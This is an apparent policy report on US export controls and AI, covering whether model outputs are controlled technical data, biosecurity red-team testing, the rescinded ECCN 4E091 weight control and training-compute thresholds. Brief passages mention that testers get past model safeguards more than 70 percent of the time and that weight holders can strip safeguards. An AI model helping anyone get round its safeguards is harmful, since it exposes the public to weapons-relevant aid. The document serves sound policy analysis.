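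Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests of whether AI models can produce controlled technical data. The Law Reform Institute, which works on AI policy and national security law, ran the tests with an expert who used to assess for the State Department whether items belong on the munitions list. They asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of defense article. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

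The testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a roadmap, so outsiders cannot tell how good the information was. A schematic for a radar that would not work may look like technical data even though it is not necessary for anything. But the testers also did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past such defenses more than 70 percent of the time, so a determined user would probably have obtained more.

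A developer could argue that its model learned from public sources and only repeats what is already published. Just Security replies that models can combine scattered facts into something no single source contained, and that giving information to one user is not the same as publishing it. Steptoe is more doubtful, writing that for BIS to treat a new arrangement of public facts as controlled technology, when a person could have assembled it from the same sources, would "seemingly go well beyond existing BIS guidance."

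Steptoe has the stronger argument when the model is only compiling published information. An answer that restates ten published papers should not need a license just because it is well organized. But that argument fails once a model works out a process that nobody has published, and models have become much better at that since Steptoe wrote in July 2024. Steptoe expected the question to become more pressing as models began to produce new ideas.

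### Unknown senders and recipients

Export rules assume that the sender knows what is being sent and who will receive it. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of the item. When Boeing ships a part, Boeing is the exporter. When someone in China gets a controlled design out of an American chatbot, the user is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter is most plausibly the company that developed and runs the model. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

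That company does not know what it is sending until the model has written it, and an expert may need hours to classify a single answer. The company often does not know who the recipient is either. In Just Security's examples, the same information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African receives it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about their nationality and location. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* describes the same mismatch between rules for "discrete transfers of an identifiable item" and a model that is continuously available online.

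Just Security argues that developers cannot classify answers in real time, cannot block whole technical fields without making their products much less useful, and cannot safely ignore the law. It found no authoritative BIS guidance on outputs, and none from the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), the State Department office that administers the ITAR. Developers may have slightly more room than Just Security's argument suggests, because they can screen for a few dangerous subjects without classifying every answer. Its own proposal is similar. The agencies would set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, and would consider whether foreign models already give the same answers.

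Running the model abroad does not necessarily avoid the problem. Under the EAR's "de minimis" rule, foreign technology mixed with US technology can be subject to the EAR if the US share of its value exceeds a set limit. Steptoe points out that this share may be impossible to calculate for a model's answer, because it is unclear which training documents produced the answer or what each was worth.

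A developer's own staff are easier to deal with because the company knows who they are. But they may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, so a foreign employee could receive controlled information without anyone intending it. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. For an AI developer, such a plan would include logging the use of internal models and screening the people with access.

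### Testing for biological weapons risk

Developers test new models before release to see whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, and these tests can break export law. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes tests in which evaluators ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols, or discuss weapon design with it at length. The evaluators record what the model revealed and how easily they got past its safeguards. The prompts, answers and reports may all contain controlled information. For example, the EAR control proprietary information on producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin.

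Many of the best evaluators are foreign, so showing them a controlled answer can be a deemed export. Permission can take a month or more, but companies want to finish testing within weeks. They can delay the release, leave the foreign experts out, or go ahead without permission and risk penalties.

The ITAR are a bigger obstacle than the EAR to working with foreign experts. Bloomfield and colleagues note that under the EAR, certain biological technologies need no license for members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Canada, Britain and the EU countries, which the researchers describe as the main sources of foreign experts, all belong to the group. The ITAR cover agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude information about biological agents. A company with a stable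 team can ask either agency for a multiyear authorization, but this helps less when it needs a new specialist at short notice.

The EAR also prohibit US persons from providing any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. Read literally, that might cover a tester who gets a model to explain how to modify a pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule should not apply to good-faith testing, but wanted BIS to say so explicitly because the penalties include prison.

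Bloomfield and colleagues report no prosecutions, and no tests that a company canceled for this reason. The best evidence of a practical problem is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations. Bloomfield and colleagues propose exceptions for approved organizations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They also think the present law has a benefit, because a company that might be liable for its model's answers has a good reason to find out what those answers are.

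### A turbine model and an engineer in India

A hypothetical engine maker in Vermont fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its turbine files so that engineers at its Indian subsidiary can use the model. The most important entry is 9E003.a.1, reproduced in *Classification Details*, an online copy of CCL entries. The entry covers technology required to develop or produce certain turbine blades made from single-crystal or directionally solidified alloys. The alloy must withstand a stress of 200 megapascals at 1,000 °C for more than 400 hours before breaking. The firm first sorts its files.

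| Files | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and open patents | Not subject to the EAR | Already public |
| Process sheets for blades that pass the 400-hour limit | 9E003.a.1 | They explain how to get past the limit |
| Process sheets for older blades that fail at 300 hours | Outside 9E003.a.1, but possibly under another entry | Nobody could reach the limit with them alone |
| Instructions for replacing a worn engine module | Outside 9E003 | A note excludes this kind of maintenance document |
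| Files on a military engine | 9E619 or the ITAR | Depends on whether the munitions list describes them |

The process sheets for the best blades may fall under the ITAR instead if the firm developed the technology mainly with Defense Department money or designed it for military use. The firm may have to document that it has used the technology in a commercial aircraft engine program.

To install the model in India, the firm has to classify the weights. It could give the model the opening lines of each controlled process sheet and check whether the model supplies the temperatures and cooling rates that follow. If the model does, the firm should treat the weights as 9E003.a.1. If it does not, the firm still cannot be sure the weights are free of controlled data, because the subsidiary would have them and could try other ways to extract the data, including more fine-tuning. The cautious course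 is to apply for a license either way.

The model could also be controlled for what it does, regardless of what training data it retains. Entry 9D004.f covers software specially designed to design the internal cooling passages of aircraft turbine blades. Entry 9D004.g covers software specially designed to predict heat, airflow and combustion conditions in aircraft turbine engines, if its predictions have been checked against real engine data. If the firm fine-tuned the model for either job, and BIS regarded the weights or the finished application as software, the product could be controlled even if every training document was public.

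The firm might instead keep the model in Vermont and let an engineer in Pune log in. If the engineer asks why single-crystal blades resist heat, the answer is in any textbook and isn't controlled. But if the engineer asks for a casting schedule and the model repeats one from a controlled process sheet, the firm has exported 9E003.a.1 technology and probably needed a license for India. This is true even if the engineer wants the schedule for a power-station turbine that no entry covers. A new schedule that appears in none of the files is harder to classify. It isn't published, and if it would produce a blade that passes the limit, it looks like required technology, even though no one at the firm wrote it down.

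Because the firm knows who is asking, it can apply for a license that names the subsidiary and the technology, log the answers, and block the casting data until BIS replies. If the engineer later transfers to Vermont on a work visa, the firm will still need to check each kind of answer, because giving the engineer the casting schedule there would be a deemed export to India.

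## ECCN 4E091, the entry written for model weights

The engine maker in Vermont has to find out what its weights contain because no entry on the CCL describes weights as such. ECCN 4E091 did so for 22 months, covering the weights of AI models trained with a very large amount of computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the entry, but it is still the best guide to how the agency might list weights if it tried again.

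### The AI Diffusion Rule

4E091 was a small part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a large regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. BIS asked for public comment only after issuing the rule, which the 2018 export control act allowed.

Most of the rule dealt with chips. BIS already required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China and a number of other countries. The rule extended that requirement to the most powerful chips going anywhere in the world, but was easier on some buyers than others. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally keep buying chips for use in those countries without applying for a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.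 The strict rules for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, did not change.

Every other country got a quota, and BIS would normally approve licenses until the country had received 790 million units of total processing performance over 2025 to 2027. That is about 165,000 chips at the control threshold of 4,800 units each, or far fewer of the most powerful chips. Data center operators that met BIS's security standards could get much more, but BIS set the limits for operators outside the partner countries about 12 months behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need.

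These limits would have achieved less if a country that could not train an advanced model could import one. BIS therefore also controlled weights, the one part of a model that a hostile government could not produce without thousands of advanced chips.

BIS gave two further reasons for concentrating on weights. First, someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into their chatbots to stop them from helping with, for example, chemical weapons. Second, a leak would be close to permanent, because anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers. A terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's full abilities forever. BIS relied on assessments by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical weapons. The intelligence assessment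 also covered cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance.

BIS wanted to delay the spread of advanced models and did not expect to prevent it permanently. It assumed that foreign developers would keep producing increasingly powerful models, which would make controls on anything behind the frontier useless. A delay would give the government and developers time to learn what each generation of models could do, and to work on safety measures, before the weights spread worldwide. BIS also accepted that a complete ban would hurt the United States, because American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

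### What BIS counted

The entry controlled only what its heading named, the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". BIS chose this threshold because models below it were already stored in many countries and foreign developers offered similar ones. Government experts had also agreed that the next generation of models, at around 10²⁶ operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if they appeared.

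BIS used "parameters" as another name for model weights, meaning any values that a model learns in training. The EAR defined "model weights" only by reference to 4E091.

The count included the mathematical operations used in the main training and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate the training data. A closed-weight model trained with 9.8×10²⁵ operations would therefore have crossed the threshold if its developer used another 3×10²⁴ to fine-tune it.

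BIS showed how to count training operations with a very simple model, a single layer in which each of *I* inputs connects to each of *O* outputs. The layer has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2*N* in total. The computer then works backwards through the layer to find how to adjust the weights, which takes twice as many operations, or 4*N*. Each piece of data therefore requires 6*N* operations, and a data set with *D* pieces requires 6*ND*.

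The same formula gives a rough idea of the model size BIS had in mind. A model that has a trillion weights and uses all of them on each of 17 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, which would have been just over the threshold. The count depended on the mathematics of the training method, not on the hardware, so more efficient chips would not have lowered it.

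A developer might still have tried to stay under the threshold by training a large "teacher" model, keeping it in the country, and using text it generated to train a smaller "student" model for export. BIS addressed this in a technical note. If more than ten percent of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher.

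Suppose that training the student took 6×10²⁵ operations, training the teacher took 9×10²⁵, and generating the teacher's text took 10²⁴. If 15 percent of the student's training used that text, the total was 1.51×10²⁶, and 4E091 covered the student even though neither model had reached the threshold alone. If the share was nine percent, the count stayed at 6×10²⁵. If the teacher was an open-weight model, the developer added only the operations used to generate the text, for a total of 6.1×10²⁵.

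A developer could not get around the ten percent limit by using several slightly different copies of one teacher, because BIS treated variants of a model as one. If several distinct unpublished teachers had contributed, only the training of the largest counted. A developer could have avoided the extra count by publishing the generated text. That seems a strange exception, since a competitor could then have trained on the same text, but BIS may have thought this would deter most developers from using it.

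### The exclusions for published models and their equivalents

BIS distinguished between open and closed models in two notes below the heading, not in the heading itself. The first note depends on a number defined in the second.

Under Note 2, the entry did not cover a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. BIS meant a match on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" (standard tests of what models can do), and assumed the developer would use the most efficient published training methods. The reasoning was that people have little reason to steal a closed model if they can download a better one for free.

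Under Note 1, the entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover a model derived from a published one, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the Note 2 number, whichever was higher. BIS wanted small companies and researchers to be able to adapt open-weight models without applying for licenses. At the time, it thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks, and it also had legal grounds for excluding published material.

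Suppose the developer of the best published model used 1.6×10²⁶ operations, and matching that model takes the same number. The notes would then have worked as follows.

| Model | Training operations | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.8×10²⁶ | No | Below the threshold in the heading |
| Closed model | 1.3×10²⁶ | No | Fewer than 1.6×10²⁶ (Note 2) |
| Closed model | 2×10²⁶ | Yes | Neither note applies |
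| The published model | 1.6×10²⁶ | No | Published (Note 1) |
| Private version of the published model | 1.6×10²⁶ plus 4×10²⁵ | No | The addition is 25 percent of the Note 2 number and does not exceed the limit |
| Private version of the published model | 1.6×10²⁶ plus 5×10²⁵ | Yes | The addition exceeds the limit |

The closed model at 2×10²⁶ operations and the private version with 4×10²⁵ added took the same total number of operations to train, but only the closed model needs a license. This makes sense if the aim is to control what a developer adds to what is already publicly available. Someone who steals the private version gains only the last fifth of its training, since the rest was already public.

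BIS gave the fixed limit in Note 1 as 2×10²⁵ operations in its explanation of the rule but as 2.5×10²⁵ in the entry. The entry is the legal text, and its figure is also more consistent with the rest because it is exactly a quarter of 10²⁶. The discrepancy doesn't affect the table, where 25 percent of the Note 2 number is higher than both figures, but it could have mattered for smaller models. If the best published model had taken 8×10²⁵ operations to train and a company had used another 2.2×10²⁵ to train it further, the total of 1.02×10²⁶ would have crossed the 10²⁶ threshold. The company would have needed a license under the explanation's figure but not under the entry's.

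The Note 2 number could rise but not fall. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If a new published method had halved the computation needed to match the best open model, a literal reading of the note would have lowered the number from 1.6×10²⁶ to 0.8×10²⁶, and the closed model at 1.3×10²⁶ would then have needed a license. BIS prevented this by adding that the number should not decrease as methods improve. The number would have risen whenever someone published a better model that took more computation to match. The note did not require the publisher to be American, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US controls by publishing its weights.

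Note 2 also had a weakness in that it compared numbers of operations, although BIS described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". BIS observed that closed developers have secret methods that get more out of the same computation. With such methods, the closed model at 1.3×10²⁶ operations might be well ahead of any published model, and Note 2 would still have excluded it from control.

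The exclusion probably exempted no models when BIS wrote it. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and closed models below that threshold were already uncontrolled. An exporter that wanted to use Note 2 later could have relied on guidance from BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department if they had published one. Otherwise, it could have asked BIS for a classification. BIS did not specify which benchmarks to combine or how to weigh them.

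### License requirements and exceptions

BIS required a license to export weights under 4E091 to any country, including Canada and Britain. It based this requirement on regional stability, and added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. The only license exception available was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which BIS created in the same rule.

AIA depended mainly on where a company had its headquarters. The recipient, or its ultimate parent, had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 partners, and the weights could not go to Macau or a D:5 country. A French company could have received weights at its data center in Chile, but a Chilean company could not have used the exception even for its office in Paris.

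The facility storing the weights also had to meet security conditions. From the regulation's wording, these seem to have applied in the partner countries too. They included a US government security standard for sensitive cloud systems, with a yearly outside audit. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to vet its staff and keep the weights on devices that no other organization used.

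To guard against slow theft over a network, one condition required the operator to limit how fast data could leave through each connection with direct or indirect access to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A server answering a thousand users at once could exceed that, so ordinary commercial services would have needed the reviewed interface.

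A company that could not use AIA had to apply for a license, and BIS gave inconsistent accounts of how it would review the application. In one passage of its explanation, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to every application involving these weights. In another, it said it would apply a presumption of approval for the partner countries and a presumption of denial for everywhere else. The regulation itself contained only a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the partner countries and the United States.

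| Recipient | Could it use AIA? | Presumption by destination, in BIS's explanation | Presumption by headquarters, in the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company in France | Yes, in a secure facility | Approval | None stated |
| French company in Chile | Yes, in a secure facility | Denial | None stated |
| Chilean company in France | No | Approval | Denial |
| Chilean company in Chile | No | Denial | Denial |

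An exporter should have followed the regulation. The difference would not have mattered to the Seattle firm selling to a Chilean shipping company, because if its model had been large enough for 4E091, BIS would have applied a presumption of denial under all three versions.

Because BIS classified model weights as technology, the deemed export rule applied to them. The license requirement was worldwide, so a developer would have needed a license to share weights with its own employees of any foreign nationality. BIS therefore exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a partner country. Its explanation used the looser phrase "persons employed" by such companies, which might have led a developer to think that short-term contractors were exempt.

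The exemption applied regardless of the employee's nationality, so an American developer could have kept its Chinese engineers working on its largest models. But it lifted only the worldwide requirement, not the anti-terrorism control, and it covered only deemed exports and reexports. Sending the weights to an employee working from Santiago was an ordinary export, for which the developer needed AIA or a license.

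### Models trained abroad and in rented data centers

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to stop developers from avoiding the US license requirement by training models abroad. It usually relies on such rules to claim jurisdiction over foreign-made items that depend on US technology, and it already had one for chips. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, can be subject to the EAR because its maker used American design software or because the factory depends on American technology.

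The rule for weights extended the same reasoning by one step. BIS treated a data center as a "plant", its advanced chips and servers as "major components" of the plant, and the trained weights as the plant's product. If the chips were subject to the EAR and fell under certain entries, such as 3A090, any 4E091 weights produced there were also subject to the EAR. BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

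A French developer that trained a model with 2×10²⁶ operations in Norway, on chips under 3A090, would therefore have needed permission from the US government to install it at a Chilean bank. Altering the model first would not have removed this requirement, because BIS specified that the rule covered models fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise modified after the original training, even on uncontrolled hardware. But the rule only made the weights subject to the EAR, and the French developer could have used License Exception AIA to move them to its own secure data center in Chile.

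In principle, the rule also covered a Chinese developer that trained a very large closed model on smuggled American chips, though BIS would have had trouble enforcing it against a company with no business in the United States. The drafting was also careless, because the rule referred readers to the paragraph on chips instead of the one on weights for the license review policy.

Foreign companies that rented computing power inside the United States posed a different problem for BIS. If an American cloud provider trained a model for the Texas subsidiary of a company from the United Arab Emirates and handed over the weights in Texas, no export took place, but the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent in seconds. BIS responded by adding an item to its list of "red flags", which are signs of a possible violation that an exporter should look into.

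Red flag 28 applied when a provider helped train a 4E091 model for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that a provider might otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation. This was weaker than a ban on training such models for foreign companies, because a customer that said it would keep the weights in the United States could still have had its model trained.

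BIS also used 4E091 to restrict training abroad. A company that received chips under AIA had to promise not to rent them out to train 4E091 models for companies from outside the favored countries. Operators of data centers that BIS had specially approved accepted a similar condition, but they could fine-tune an existing 4E091 model using up to 25 percent as many operations as its original training took. The entry therefore affected many companies that never intended to export weights, because it limited what their customers could do with their chips.

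### Access over the internet

BIS placed no new restriction on using a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The rule would not have stopped a company in Chile, or even one in China, from continuing to pay for answers from an American model whose weights it could not have received.

BIS chose this deliberately because it wanted people around the world to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in a few well-guarded places. A reason to treat API access differently from weights is that a developer that runs the model itself can keep its safeguards in place, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It cannot reliably do any of this once the customer has the weights.

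The exemption also covered data centers abroad. BIS told approved operators that they could offer API access, or rent out computing power for running models, to anyone the other rules allowed. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed the same restriction on computers in the United States. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took a very different view of remote access in its letter about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

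### Non-enforcement and rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. These objections were to the whole rule, and the one about foreign relations fits the chip quotas better than the control on weights. For example, the list of partners left out Poland and Portugal, though both belong to NATO and the European Union.

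The announcement did not change the regulations. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explained soon afterwards that the text would stay the same until BIS published a formal notice, and that BIS had told its officials "not to enforce" the rule in the meantime. The entry therefore appears to have stayed on the CCL for another 18 months. During that time, a developer that sent 4E091 weights to Chile without a license would have broken the regulation as written, and only the announcement would have protected it from enforcement.

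In the chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said this formalized the decision of May 2025. The rescinded regulations included 4E091, and the notice amended part 774, which contains the CCL. BIS also removed the worldwide license requirement for chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, restored the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries.

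In the November rule, BIS warns, much as it did in January 2025, that hostile governments could use advanced models for purposes including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But it now tries to prevent this by controlling who can use large amounts of computing power, and it has put nothing in place of the entry for weights. As a result, an exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A developer sending the same company a finished model might not need one, unless the rules on recipients and uses applied or BIS had sent it a letter. Few developers are likely to do so, because the weights of their best models are among their most valuable secrets.

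## Training compute as the dividing line

Anyone who drafts a successor to 4E091 will have to decide which models are advanced enough to control. BIS set the 4E091 threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Training compute is a good way to find the largest training runs, but it has always been a rough guide to what a model can do. It has become less reliable since 2024, as developers have found more ways to improve a model without a larger training run.

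### Why BIS chose compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons in its 2025 rule for using training compute as the dividing line, and relied on a third without stating it. The first was that compute correlates with performance. BIS cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its parameter count, training data size and compute. It acknowledged disagreement about whether extra compute should go into more parameters or more data, but saw a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance when the architecture is fixed. That consensus does not cover comparisons between models of different designs and ages, which an export control has to make.

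The second reason was that developers set a "compute budget" before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether the finished weights will need a license. They learn how well the model performs only after training.

The unstated reason for using training compute as the dividing line is that operations can be counted, and two people with the same records should get about the same answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists quantifiability as one of the features that make compute practical to govern. Much of the CCL already relies on measurable criteria. The entry for turbine blades, for example, uses the number of hours an alloy lasts under a stated stress and temperature.

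### The 6ND estimate

The usual estimate of training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the formula from BIS's single-layer example, in which two of the six operations are for processing a token and four are for learning from it.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10¹¹) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10¹³) takes 6 × 4×10¹¹ × 4×10¹³ = 9.6×10²⁵ operations, which is 4 percent below BIS's threshold. Training it on 5 percent more tokens would raise the total to 1.008×10²⁶, which is above the threshold, though users would probably not notice a difference between the two models.

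For a model this close to the line, the details of the estimate matter. The formula leaves out the computation a language model uses to compare tokens with one another, which adds up when texts are long. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters used. Developers also repeat some calculations to save memory, which can raise the number of operations the chips perform from 6ND to about 8ND. BIS would probably have left out these repeats, because its count did not depend on the hardware.

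Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute, and most public figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists Epoch's counting rules. Epoch adds pretraining and fine-tuning together, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and does not adjust for numerical precision. A developer that counted the multiplication and addition as one operation would report 5×10²⁵ operations for a model that Epoch puts at 10²⁶.

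If a developer does not publish its parameter and token counts, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. If those are not available either, it estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. That method assumes a link between compute and performance, so its estimates cannot be used as evidence for the link.

### Better algorithms and better data

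A fixed threshold weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured these savings for 2019 to 2025. They took a published training recipe and a public data set from each year, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of roughly 44, or about 1.9 per year. If training efficiency for frontier models improved at that pace, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about 2.8×10²⁵ in January 2027.

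The frontier may not have moved at that pace. The largest of these experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of BIS's threshold, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Other improvements matter more for large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Small experiments therefore cannot show how quickly the 10²⁶ threshold became outdated.

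This creates a dispute over whether to count raw operations or "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for the efficiency of the methods. If the developer of the 9.6×10²⁵ model used methods twice as efficient as those of January 2025, the model's effective compute would be 1.92×10²⁶, well over the line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls effective compute "highly promising". But BIS would have to choose a baseline year and a multiplier for each method, and the best evidence for the multiplier would be the developer's unpublished experiments.

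Even with identical methods, the same amount of training computation can produce different models. A developer could spend 10²⁶ operations training a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens, or one with 40 billion parameters on 420 trillion tokens. The smaller model would be cheaper to run but probably weaker. According to Patel and Han, leading developers make this trade-off, training on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of the computation.

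### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. To see how much reinforcement learning adds, researchers can compare models with the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

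In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found a similar pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress outside pretraining was therefore about half the overall rate (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. The estimate also includes gains from longer reasoning when the model is in use, so it overstates the gains from reinforcement learning alone.

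A compute threshold can include reinforcement learning, and 4E091 did count later training, but it is hard to decide which operations to count. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes two operations per parameter per token, and is then trained on them, which takes six. If the developer of the 9.6×10²⁵-operation model runs reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts, the training step adds 3.6×10²⁴ operations, for a total of 9.96×10²⁵, which is still under the 10²⁶ threshold. Counting the generation step as well adds another 1.2×10²⁴ and brings the total to 1.008×10²⁶, which is over it.

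BIS excluded collecting and curating training data, and the developer could argue that generating attempts counts as collecting data. BIS could answer that the attempts are part of training, which seems the more natural reading. The question matters more when a developer discards most attempts. If the model learns from only one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes more than three times as much computation as the learning.

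### Extra computation at the time of use

A developer or customer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights, by letting it reason longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this threatens "this entire approach of training-compute thresholds", because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. Ord reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, showing that performance had not plateaued after a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

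Extra computation does not help every model equally. Ord notes that getting past a plateau takes a lot of research, and that giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models arrived. But heavier reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use came within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch's four measures, in which models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

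BIS could not fix this by adding the computation used to run a model to its training total. The 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8×10¹¹ operations for each token it generates. Running it 10,000 times on one problem, at 10,000 tokens per run, takes 8×10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a millionth of the training total, yet it may produce an answer the model could not have produced in a single run.

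A workable rule would need a rate for converting between the two kinds of computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cautions that this rate could vary with the task. Ord's deeper objection is that such a threshold would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. That fits badly with the CCL, which classifies items. The same weights could fall below the threshold on a customer's small server and above it in a large data center. Ord tentatively suggests keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one for some other systems.

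### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation, or training a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs, can pass on some of the teacher's abilities without the compute used to train the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep comparably capable models below regulatory thresholds. It calls the saving substantial but gives no figure, and the saving surely varies with the teacher and the task.

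It does give a figure for fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. For the 9.6×10²⁵ model, that is under 10²⁴ operations, so the total would stay below 9.7×10²⁵. The model might gain important new abilities from fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, with very little increase in its compute total.

BIS anticipated distillation and, in some cases, added the teacher's operations to the student's total under 4E091. But a company that collects answers from a rival's closed model does not know how much computation the rival used, so it could not calculate the total, and BIS could do so only with the rival's help. A future rule would also have to specify whether the teacher's own teachers count. If they do, the totals would grow with every generation of models, and even a small model could exceed the threshold.

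Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. It overlaps with distillation, but a developer may also use it to rewrite or extend existing data without a stronger teacher model. Patel and Han write that the leading labs obviously use it widely, but their experiments did not test whether it works. The evidence that it weakens a compute threshold is therefore indirect. Their 12-fold gain from better public data shows how much the contents of a data set can matter when the number of operations stays the same.

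Under BIS's counting rules, two developers could also have done the same amount of work with the same helper model and ended up on opposite sides of the line, because one used it to write synthetic data and the other to filter existing text. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2×10¹¹ operations per token in either task. For 40 trillion tokens, that comes to 8×10²⁴ operations, enough to take the 9.6×10²⁵ model to 1.04×10²⁶. BIS would have counted the operations used to write synthetic text if the text was unpublished and made up more than ten percent of the training, but it would have left out those used for filtering because it excluded data curation.

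### How many models have passed 10²⁶

The largest known training run is now well above BIS's threshold. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch's database in December 2026 is about 9.4×10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out that September. The top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is probably absent more because figures for its models are missing than because its training runs are smaller.

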